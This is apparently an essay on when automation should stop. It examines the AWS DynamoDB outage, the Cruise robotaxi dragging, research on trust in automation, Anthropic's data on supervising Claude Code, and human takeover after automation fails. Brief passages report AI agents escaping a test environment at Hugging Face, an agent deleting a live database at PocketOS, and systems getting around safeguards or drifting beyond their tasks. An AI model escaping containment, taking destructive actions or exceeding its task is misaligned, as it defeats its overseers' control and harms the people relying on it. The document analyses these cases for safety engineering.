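The trouble began with automation that carried on when it should have stopped. Several copies of a program update the address records for DynamoDB, a database service. Before applying a new set of records, each copy checks once that its set is newer than the one in use. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it wrote its records, and it replaced new records with much older ones. A clean-up process started by another copy then deleted the old records, which left the service with no address. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state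 that blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

Other AWS systems depended on DynamoDB and did not recover when it did. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and its attempts to re-register them took so long that the attempts expired and went back into the queue. The system made no progress until engineers, starting at 4:14 a.m., limited incoming work and restarted parts of it. The disruption created a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines, so some of them went into service before their settings arrived.

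These machines failed their health checks, in some cases even though they and the equipment in front of them were healthy. AWS's automation removed them and put them back when they next passed. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, and the overload triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole group of equipment out of use when it appears to be broken. The remaining equipment could not carry some customers' traffic. The same kind of failure occurred on a much smaller scale in the health-check incident from Sillito and Kutomi's study.

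AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., shortly after the underlying systems recovered. While it was off, equipment that had really failed would have stayed in use until somebody noticed. The engineers accepted that risk because the automatic stops were doing more harm than the faults they were meant to contain.

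The main disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Among other effects, people who called companies using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. AWS then turned off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the timing error. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

### The Cruise robotaxi

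On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph; its software registers a side impact |
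| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound; it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

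The emergency stop was correct, though late. The car ended it after a twentieth of a second to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's software tried to reach one out of the flow of traffic, which is sensible after a minor side impact. As Koopman points out, calling a stop a minimal risk condition does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

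The car had evidence that the impact was not minor. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, blamed errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent also thought that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. Only the spinning wheel cut the movement short, and without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

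Koopman suspects that earlier criticism influenced the design. Cruise cars had repeatedly stopped in the road and blocked traffic, including emergency crews, so the company had a strong motive to get stopped cars out of the way. This is conjecture, but it fits the trade-off between the two errors, since a company criticized for cars that stop too often may end up with cars that move again too soon.

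The woman survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging. A law firm's review, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but never pointed out the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how they respond after a collision. Koopman argues that after a crash a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car.

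### Is stopping safe in itself?

These failures support a serious objection to treating the ability to stop as a safety property. Stopping changes the state of a system, and the new state can be worse, so making an agent more willing to stop does not necessarily make it safer.

Sometimes there is no safe state to stop in. In Perez's example of a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. An aircraft in flight cannot stop either, and switching off one function left the Ethiopian crew unable to control theirs.

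A stop that is safe for one unit may be dangerous when many units stop together. Facebook's sites and Amazon's load balancers followed rules that work well for isolated faults. Software makes simultaneous stops more likely, because thousands of copies of a program can apply the same rule to the same misleading evidence within seconds.

Stopping can also leave work half done. During the AWS outage, automation began replacing machines in customers' data warehouses but could not start the new ones. The warehouses were stuck in a "modifying" state, and customers could not use them. AWS did not free the last of them until 4:05 the next morning, almost fourteen hours after the main disruption ended. A halted agent can leave similar unfinished work, such as the queued restart in the payment example.

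To meet this objection, engineers have to design a stop like any other operation, with a destination and a limit on how many units may stop together. Older industries already do this. A process plant has a written shutdown sequence and automatic equipment that brings it to a defined safe state, often designed so that a loss of power also moves the plant towards that state. Escalators on the Washington metro make ordinary stops gradually, within 60 inches, because a sudden stop can throw people off their feet. When an American court halts dangerous work, federal law allows for the work to end in a "safe and orderly manner".

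Suppose a service runs on ten machines and needs seven to carry its traffic, and a faulty health check marks all ten as broken. If the load balancer may remove only three at once, the service keeps running. Without that limit, it goes down. If five of the machines really are broken, the same limit leaves two of them in use, and about two in seven requests fail. That may still be better than sending all the traffic to five machines that cannot carry it. But the limit would be a bad choice if the broken machines were corrupting data, because each one left running would do lasting damage.

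The reply works better for some cases than for others. A limit on removals addresses the AWS failover directly, and Amazon chose one. At Facebook, a limit would have kept some name servers reachable, but they would have directed users to data centres that were still cut off.

Cruise is the hardest case for the reply because its engineers had already designed a safe state for the car to reach by pulling over. Pulling over did harm because the software had wrongly assessed the car's situation beforehand. A designed stop therefore also needs a check that the way to the safe state is safe, and a fallback for when the system cannot determine this. A car that has just hit something can reasonably stay put and call for help. A half-finished database change has no equivalent fallback unless its designers have created points at which it can wait.

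Designed stops also add machinery that can fail. Perez describes malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 that could reprogram the controllers responsible for bringing the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The objection shows that a safety argument cannot rely on counting stops without examining what happens after them. It does not show that automation should carry on when it is doing harm. Knight's router had no reason to keep trading, and halting it would have limited the loss, even though somebody still had to sell the unwanted shares. Some actions, such as an irreversible deletion, have no tolerable stopping point once they have begun, so the protection has to come before they start.

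### Six ways for a stop to fail

Perez's *The Law of Stop* describes six scenarios, drawn from research and documented incidents, in which a stop fails for different reasons. Most of them resemble something in the cases above, but only loosely.

| Perez's scenario | Why the stop fails | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations | Too fast, and hard to undo | Knight Capital; PocketOS |
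| A connected oven overheats with only a child in the room | The person present has no means of stopping it | Cruise, in part: rescuers had to ask remote staff to keep the car still |
| An agent diverts power from desalination plants | Halting the agent does not bring the water back | The AWS outage, which continued after engineers had repaired the first fault |
| A system gets around a safeguard and causes a catastrophe | Evidence is scarce and the system resists | None |
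| An assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step justifies a stop | 737 MAX, in part: repeated movements added up |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The stop is available and required, but unused | Lion Air 610, in part: the crew did not use the cut-off switches |

None of the six cases involved a system that resisted being stopped. The router, the flight-control function and the address automation did great damage because stopping failed. The router lacked a counter, the flight-control function lacked a comparison, and the address automation relied on an outdated check. Resistance still deserves attention, as shown by the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment.

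The six scenarios also omit much of what went wrong at Facebook, AWS and Cruise. In each scenario, the stop is missing, late, resisted, unused or unable to repair the damage. None describes a stop that works as designed and causes the harm itself. Perez discusses such stops elsewhere, under process plants and railways, so the gap is more in the list than in the theory. Anyone using the list to check an operational agent would need to add at least one more scenario, in which many healthy units remove themselves from service at the same time.

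A missing stop may still be the more common problem. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes nobody had clear authority to intervene. The 80 percent figure is weak evidence about automated operations, because the database covers AI harms of every kind and, like other incident collections, leaves out most near misses.

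People may not use a stop even when it works and is within reach. Perez cites an aviation finding that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in the go-around that the rules require, although the pilots have the controls and the authority to do it. The crew of Lion Air 610 had a better reason for not stopping the automation, since nobody had told them that MCAS existed. At Knight, staff watched the positions grow while the router stayed connected. After the death on the Boston escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop button, which had already been there when the person died. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one rescue cannot show that the campaign worked.

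## How does stopping affect people's trust in automation?

People watch a machine less closely when they trust it, so they are slower to stop it themselves. The automation's own stops also affect how much people trust it. Suppose the payment agent abandons a failed repair at three in the morning and wakes an engineer. She may think less of the agent because it couldn't finish, or she may feel safer leaving it alone the next night because it called her when it should have. Her reaction matters for safety, but little of the research on trust in automation looks at stopping directly, and most of it is about aircraft, ships, factories and laboratory simulations.

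The standard vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation* by Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They define *use* as voluntarily switching automation on or off, *misuse* as relying on it too much, and *disuse* as neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. They blame disuse largely on false alarms, which are common because designers often ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they set alarm thresholds.

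*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much and too little trust. Pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Errors by people (misuse and disuse) and errors by the automation (missed and false stops) can compound each other. If the payment agent keeps restarting a service when it should have stopped, an engineer who is watching can still step in, but one who trusts the agent too much probably isn't watching. A false stop may cost only half an hour of sales, but if the engineer responds by switching the agent off for good, the shop also loses the repairs the agent would have got right.

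### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or any kind of automation. Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour. People's beliefs about the automation shape their trust, and their trust shapes what they intend to do, but other factors also affect what they do. For example, an engineer may approve an agent's next step because she trusts the agent, or because payments are failing and she has no time to read the logs.

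Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that these categories adapt an older account that bases trust between people on ability, integrity and benevolence. Because a machine has no good intentions to judge, "purpose" refers to the designer's intentions.

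On this theory, a single stop could both lower and raise trust in the agent. The unfinished repair counts against the agent's performance. But if the agent reports that two fixes failed and that the evidence no longer supports its diagnosis, the stop also counts in favor of its process. An engineer who sees only that payments are still slow sees only the reason to trust the agent less. Lee and See did not test this prediction. They do cite findings that trust based on several factors can be stable while trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, but these findings come from studies of relationships between people.

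McGrath and colleagues describe a 2015 model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust into a general disposition to trust automation, a response to the current situation, and what a person has learned from experience with the system. An agent's record of stops would mainly affect the learned part. They also compare two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In the one on robots, the robot's characteristics mattered most, and the people and their surroundings had little influence. In the one on AI, users' expertise and the level of risk also predicted trust. Results from one kind of machine may therefore not hold for another.

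### Trusting the right parts at the right time

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine: calibration, resolution and specificity. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trusting it beyond its capabilities is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trusting it too little is distrust, which can lead to disuse. *Resolution* is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. If the agent's success rate falls from 95 to 60 percent and the engineer trusts it almost as much as before, her trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows particular functions of the automation, or changes in its ability from one moment to the next.

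Suppose the payment agent repairs 95 percent of faults that follow a recent release, but only 40 percent of database faults. If 900 out of 1,000 faults follow a recent release and the other 100 are database faults, it repairs 895 overall. An engineer who expects it to succeed about 90 percent of the time is right on average, but she trusts it far too much with database faults and slightly too little with the rest.

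Stopping improves the calibration of trust only if the agent stops more often on faults it handles badly. Suppose the agent now learns to escalate, and passes the engineer 80 of the 100 database faults and 45 of the 900 release faults, which are no harder than the other release faults. It carries on with the remaining 875 and repairs about 820 of them, or 94 percent. The engineer can now trust the agent more when it carries on, and she knows that it handles most of the faults it escalates badly. If the agent had escalated 125 faults at random, its success rate on the rest would still be 89.5 percent, and she would learn nothing from its stops about which faults it handles badly.

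### Why automation that never shows its limits invites over-reliance

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Soon after the ship left Bermuda, its navigation receiver lost the signal from its satellite antenna and began estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The receiver marked the change with a few short chirps and small letters on its display, and the autopilot kept steering by the estimates. The ship appeared to the officers to be exactly on course, but it was steadily drifting and was about 17 miles off course when it ran aground.

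The receiver had detected that it could no longer work properly, but the autopilot carried on with no obvious change. A loud alarm, or an autopilot that needed an officer's approval before steering by estimates, would have given the crew a reason to check their position another way.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this kind of over-reliance experimentally in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulation did several tasks at once while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants noticed only 33 percent of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed 82 percent. Constant reliability seems to have led participants to check the gauges less.

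A well-placed stop might keep engineers alert much as an occasional failure does, because it also reminds them that the automation has limits. It might also do less harm than a failure, which nobody would cause in a production system just to keep engineers alert. The effect of stopping is an inference, because the automation in the experiment never stopped or reported a limit.

Sceptical staff may not solve the problem. In one result that Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of the failures, and people who scored low caught 18.7 percent, so even the better group missed almost half. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say that the idea needs more research.

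A long record without a stop is also ambiguous. If the payment agent has run for six months without escalating anything, it may have met no fault beyond its abilities, or it may be unable to recognise one. In *Rethinking Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) draw on philosophy to distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party is really like, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. The engineer's trust in the agent could be well grounded by luck, but six months without an escalation don't justify trusting it to stop. To justify that trust, she would need to see how the agent behaves when it meets a limit, in live work or in a test.

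### What engineers at NASA trusted

*Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few field studies of trust in automated software engineering. The researchers spent ten weeks observing NASA engineers who wrote control software with an autonomous tool. They identified four influences on the engineers' trust: the tool's transparency, its usability, its social context and the organisation's processes around it. They came to see this trust as trust in the engineers' collaboration with the tool, more than in the tool itself.

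In *Episode 4*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, Widder said that the tool generated code for an upcoming space mission and that NASA was still developing it when the engineers began to use it. Everyone involved agreed on what would count as harm, such as a spacecraft crashing or failing far from Earth. The engineers cared intensely about the mission's success and needed a tool that worked.

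Each of the four influences suggests a lesson about stopping. For transparency, an agent should explain why it stopped. For usability, people should be able to resume its work easily, or they will look for ways around the stop. The social context matters because an engineer who has never seen the agent stop may still have heard from colleagues that it gives up too easily. Finally, an organisation's reviews and tests can let people rely on a tool's output without trusting every piece of it. If the payment agent's changes go through a working gate, engineers don't need to trust the agent as much to decline a bad step.

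These are inferences from a study of one organisation, and Widder and colleagues did not compare a version of the tool that stopped with one that carried on. The tool also generated code, which engineers can inspect, test and throw away long before a spacecraft runs it, whereas when an agent repairing a live system restarts something, the restart takes effect immediately. The study supports the view that trust depends on much more than a tool's accuracy. It doesn't show that people trust a tool more because it stops well, although Bilal and colleagues cite it to support making stopping part of the safety case.

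### False alarms and misses

Experiments on warning systems come closer to comparing missed stops with false ones. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which here means only getting on with other work while the alarm is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance, because people stop believing the alarm, and misses to reduce reliance, because people stop assuming that silence means nothing is wrong.

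Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while they monitored a simulated system for faults, with an automated aid to warn them. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, as expected. But an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more.

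If the same is true of agents, a run of false stops would make engineers slower to answer escalations. They would also watch the agent more closely while it works, even though false stops are not direct evidence of whether it misses necessary ones. Missed stops would also make engineers watch the agent more closely, but they would still take its escalations seriously.

False stops make people less responsive to later stops, which affects where to set the stopping threshold. If a missed stop does nine times as much immediate harm as a false one, the agent should stop when the probability that a stop is needed exceeds 0.1. If the lost responsiveness does as much harm as the immediate harm of a false stop, the total harm of a false stop doubles. The threshold then rises to $2/(2+9)$, or about 0.18, so the agent should stop somewhat less readily. Nobody seems to have measured this extra harm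 for agents in operations, so the size of the correction is unknown.

An unreliable aid can be worse than no aid. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies to compare how people performed with and without an aid. Performance fell roughly in line with the aid's reliability, and when reliability was below about 70 percent, people did better without the aid.

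People could have ignored a bad aid, so the losses suggest that they kept depending on it, or at least that it distracted them. Reliability also mattered more when people had a heavy workload, probably because they needed the aid to keep up with their other tasks. An engineer handling an outage is in much the same position. The 70 percent figure isn't a passing threshold for an agent, because it is an average over laboratory tasks and doesn't separate the two errors or account for how much harm each one does. The share of an agent's stops that are false also depends on how often a stop is needed.

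#### How far alarms resemble stops

An escalation is like an alarm in that both call for a person's attention. But a false stop is more disruptive than a false alarm of the same length, because it also interrupts the work. An escalation can also include the evidence behind it, so an engineer who can check it doesn't have to rely only on the agent's track record.

Ignoring a stop also has different effects from ignoring an alarm. When someone ignores an alarm, everything continues as before, but when she ignores an agent's request for approval, the agent waits and the repair remains unfinished. The easy way to get rid of the request is therefore to approve it, and after many needless requests, a busy engineer may start approving them without reading them. This means we can learn something from the experiments about escalations and approval requests, but much less about rollbacks and shutdowns,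 which change the system whether or not anyone pays attention.

There is less evidence from working software teams. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022) describes a tool at the telecoms company Ericsson that sends fault reports to the team that should fix them. It assigned about 30 percent of the reports itself, with about 75 percent accuracy, and left the rest to people. Interviewees still recalled automatic assignments that had lowered engineers' trust. One described getting five very similar reports within a week or even a few days, after which people ask, "Why do we have this thing?" An agent that declines most tasks may therefore still lose trust if it keeps making the same mistake on the rest.

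In some fighter aircraft, the automation can stop the pilot. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions, and the system waits until almost the last moment to act. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied the system's test pilots and found that their trust depended partly on its transparency and reputation and on their suspicion of it. The designers' ranking makes sense if pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly, because it can't prevent a crash when it is off. But waiting until the last moment works only if the automation can predict that moment well, and few repair agents can predict exactly when a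 failing database will become unrecoverable.

### What happens when automation shows its uncertainty

Automation can also show its limits before it has to stop. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which 30 flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its confidence at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy better.

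The reversals are especially relevant to stopping because these pilots abandoned a failing course of action, as the agent in the payment example should have done after its second restart. However, the pilots did the stopping themselves, and the aid only helped them see that they should.

In a driving experiment, better performance went with lower trust. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive. These drivers trusted the car less than the other group did, and on average they took control faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. In this experiment, the drivers with less trust could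 safely pay less attention, but how well people perform after taking over from automation is a separate and harder problem.

Similar results hold for text from language models. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase of doubt, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, although they still followed some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So the wording of an escalation may matter as well as its content.

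In all three experiments, people used the automation better when they could see its uncertainty. In the two that report a clear change in trust, trust fell. A company that judges its agent by how much users trust it could therefore reject the design that makes its users safer. However, the benefit depends on how well the uncertainty shown separates good actions from bad ones. If the payment agent were equally uncertain about good and bad repairs, showing that uncertainty would slow the engineer down without helping her choose.

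*Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023) drew on interviews with 17 developers and found that their trust depended on the situation and that the tools gave them few cues for judging when to rely on the output. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) lists communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations among the properties that would make an AI software engineer worthy of trust, rather than merely trusted. The paper is a proposal and includes no experiment on how users would respond.

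Explanations can't easily replace honest signals of uncertainty. Baltes and colleagues report that explaining an AI system's output does not consistently increase trust and often lowers it, which is appropriate when the explanation exposes an error. But people sometimes trust a system just because it appears to have explained itself, so they might trust an agent more than they should if it always gives a fluent reason for continuing.

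### How people supervise AI agents in practice

The experiments above used simulators and quizzes. The most detailed field data on how people supervise working AI agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve the agent's actions one by one or let it run without approval, and they can interrupt it at any time.

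New users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Among experienced users, this rose to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does between two messages from the user.)

Anthropic interprets these two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits Lee and See's idea of specificity, in which people learn when to trust a system and when not to. If trust were a single quantity, the trends would seem to conflict, since one suggests that trust rises with experience and the other that it falls. Another possible explanation is that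 experienced users give the agent harder tasks, on which it needs more correction. People who disliked the agent may also have given up before they became experienced.

The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Many stops by both the agent and users were therefore part of ordinary collaboration, not responses to danger.

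These figures don't measure whether an interruption came in time, or whether a question prevented a mistake or only wasted the user's time. Most of the work was also software development, where users can usually undo an error. Supervision that suits a coding session may not suit an agent that can delete a live database in nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did.

Approvals are even harder to interpret. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. The agent may mostly ask to do sensible things, or people may have stopped reading the requests, and we can't determine which from the approval rate.

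Baltes and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. Their review of research on trust found that software engineering papers rarely define the term, while papers in related fields usually build on an established model. Some studies of AI assistants, including some by employees of companies that sell them, treat a high acceptance rate for the tool's output as a sign of trust. But people also accept output because they are short of time or because a mistake would do little harm. Even if acceptance did measure trust, it wouldn't show whether the trust was deserved.

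Suppose the payment team's engineers approve 80 percent of the agent's proposed changes in January and 95 percent in June. The agent may have improved, the engineers may have learned which requests are safe, or they may be tired of being asked. To find out, the team could occasionally insert a harmless test request that any careful reader would refuse. If the engineers still refuse nearly all of these in June, the higher approval rate probably comes from a better agent or more experienced engineers. If they approve most of them, the agent's pauses for permission no longer protect the system, even though the agent stops every time it should.

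## Can people take over when automation stops?

Many stops help only if a person takes over. When the payment agent abandons a repair at three in the morning, payments stay slow until an engineer works out what happened and fixes the problem. Even if the agent stopped at the right moment, the outcome depends on someone who has just woken up and may not have repaired the service by hand for a year.

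### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. They therefore have to handle the rarest and hardest cases without the routine work that used to give them practice.

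Suppose six engineers used to repair 1,200 faults a year in the payment system, or 200 each. The agent now repairs all but 12, so each engineer handles two a year, both of which the agent could not fix.

Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An expert who has spent years watching automation may have lost this skill through lack of practice, and will then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades when it is rarely used. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

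Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In that time they worked out what was about to happen and what they would do about it. Someone who has to take over at once has no time for this and has only the raw readings.

Telling operators to watch more closely doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites attention studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

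Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and experience in industry, and includes no experiment of its own. Later researchers have turned part of its argument into a general claim that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the "automation conundrum". A practitioner's blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's observations to people who supervise AI agents.

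### What happens in experiments when automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who were "out of the loop", meaning that automation had been doing the task for them. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped participants with a navigation task and then failed. After that, participants made decisions more slowly, and this was associated with a weaker grasp of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the grasp was weaker most likely because participants had moved from working through the problem to passively receiving answers. The effect depended on how much control participants had kept.

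Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when automation does more of the work, or when it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. With a higher degree of automation, performance tended to be better in routine operation but worse after the automation broke down completely. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a complete breakdown. Only nine of the studies measured performance after a breakdown, and several of those found no effect.

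The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For the payment agent, that would mean going from showing an engineer the likely cause of a fault to deciding to restart the service. An engineer who still chooses the repair has to keep thinking about the system.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, automation highlighted conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the students decided what to do. For the other half, the automation moved one of the aircraft by itself. In both groups, it missed 6 of 30 conflicts without warning. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups resolved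 a similar share of them.

Students in both groups also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt more overloaded or tired than usual. The same could happen to an engineer woken by an outage. However, several results from the team's previous study did not replicate, so the findings on overload and tiredness are less certain than the difference in speed.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results can be used to predict performance in complex work, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and a payment system with dozens of interacting services is more like the complex systems Jamieson and Skraaning have in mind than like a student's simulator. The experiments give good reason to expect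 that engineers will do worse at taking over from a more capable agent, but they can't show how much worse.

### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average times that drivers took to respond when they had to take over from an automated car. The times come from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Each is measured from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports a mean of 2.72 seconds across 520 such values in the literature, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

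The spread in takeover times matters more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues describe one experiment in which people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.24 seconds). In another, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after 19.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 9.3 seconds), so a driver one standard deviation slower than average needed about 29 seconds. Across the studies, the standard deviation rose with the mean, so people with more time to respond also differ more in how long they take.

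Even the slowest of the 520 values is an average over a group of drivers. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of times. If a design allows only the average time, many people will be too slow to take over. In an on-call rota too, the engineer who sleeps through the first call matters more than the typical one.

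Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a phone or other device, or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

These times measure how long a driver takes to first act, which may be well before the driver is in control. The drivers in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* pressed a button to take over after 3.12 seconds on average. They then needed another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car, and in the slowest case 21.2 seconds. On-call systems often record when an engineer acknowledges an alert, which is comparable to the driver's button press.

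### The late, abrupt handover

Automation can make takeover harder by hiding a problem until the automation can no longer cope. Bainbridge called this camouflage. Automatic control counteracts a fault, so the readings stay normal and operators do not see the trend until it is beyond control.

Suppose the payment service runs on ten machines and needs seven. A new release leaks memory, so the agent restarts each machine when its memory is full, which takes ten minutes. At first each machine needs a restart every 100 minutes, so on average one of the ten is down. As traffic grows, memory fills faster. When each machine needs a restart every 50 minutes, two are down on average, and customers still notice nothing. When the interval falls to 25 minutes, four are down and the service fails. The agent then stops and calls an engineer, who takes over a failing service with no spare capacity and doesn't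 know that the trouble began hours ago.

The response times showed no problem until the end, but the agent's restarts had doubled long before the failure. Bainbridge recommended that automation watch for unusual movement like this as well as correct it, and that automatic systems "fail obviously". An agent that escalated when the restarts doubled would give the engineer time to investigate while the service still worked.

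Some cars also hand over too late. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Few drivers who relied on the request could have responded in time. An alert driver can sometimes take over without a request. In the simulator trials analysed in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers received no warning but took over before the trial ended in 85.6 percent of cases. The other 14.4 percent were not all crashes, because the milder trials ended before the car had drifted far.

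#### Air France 447

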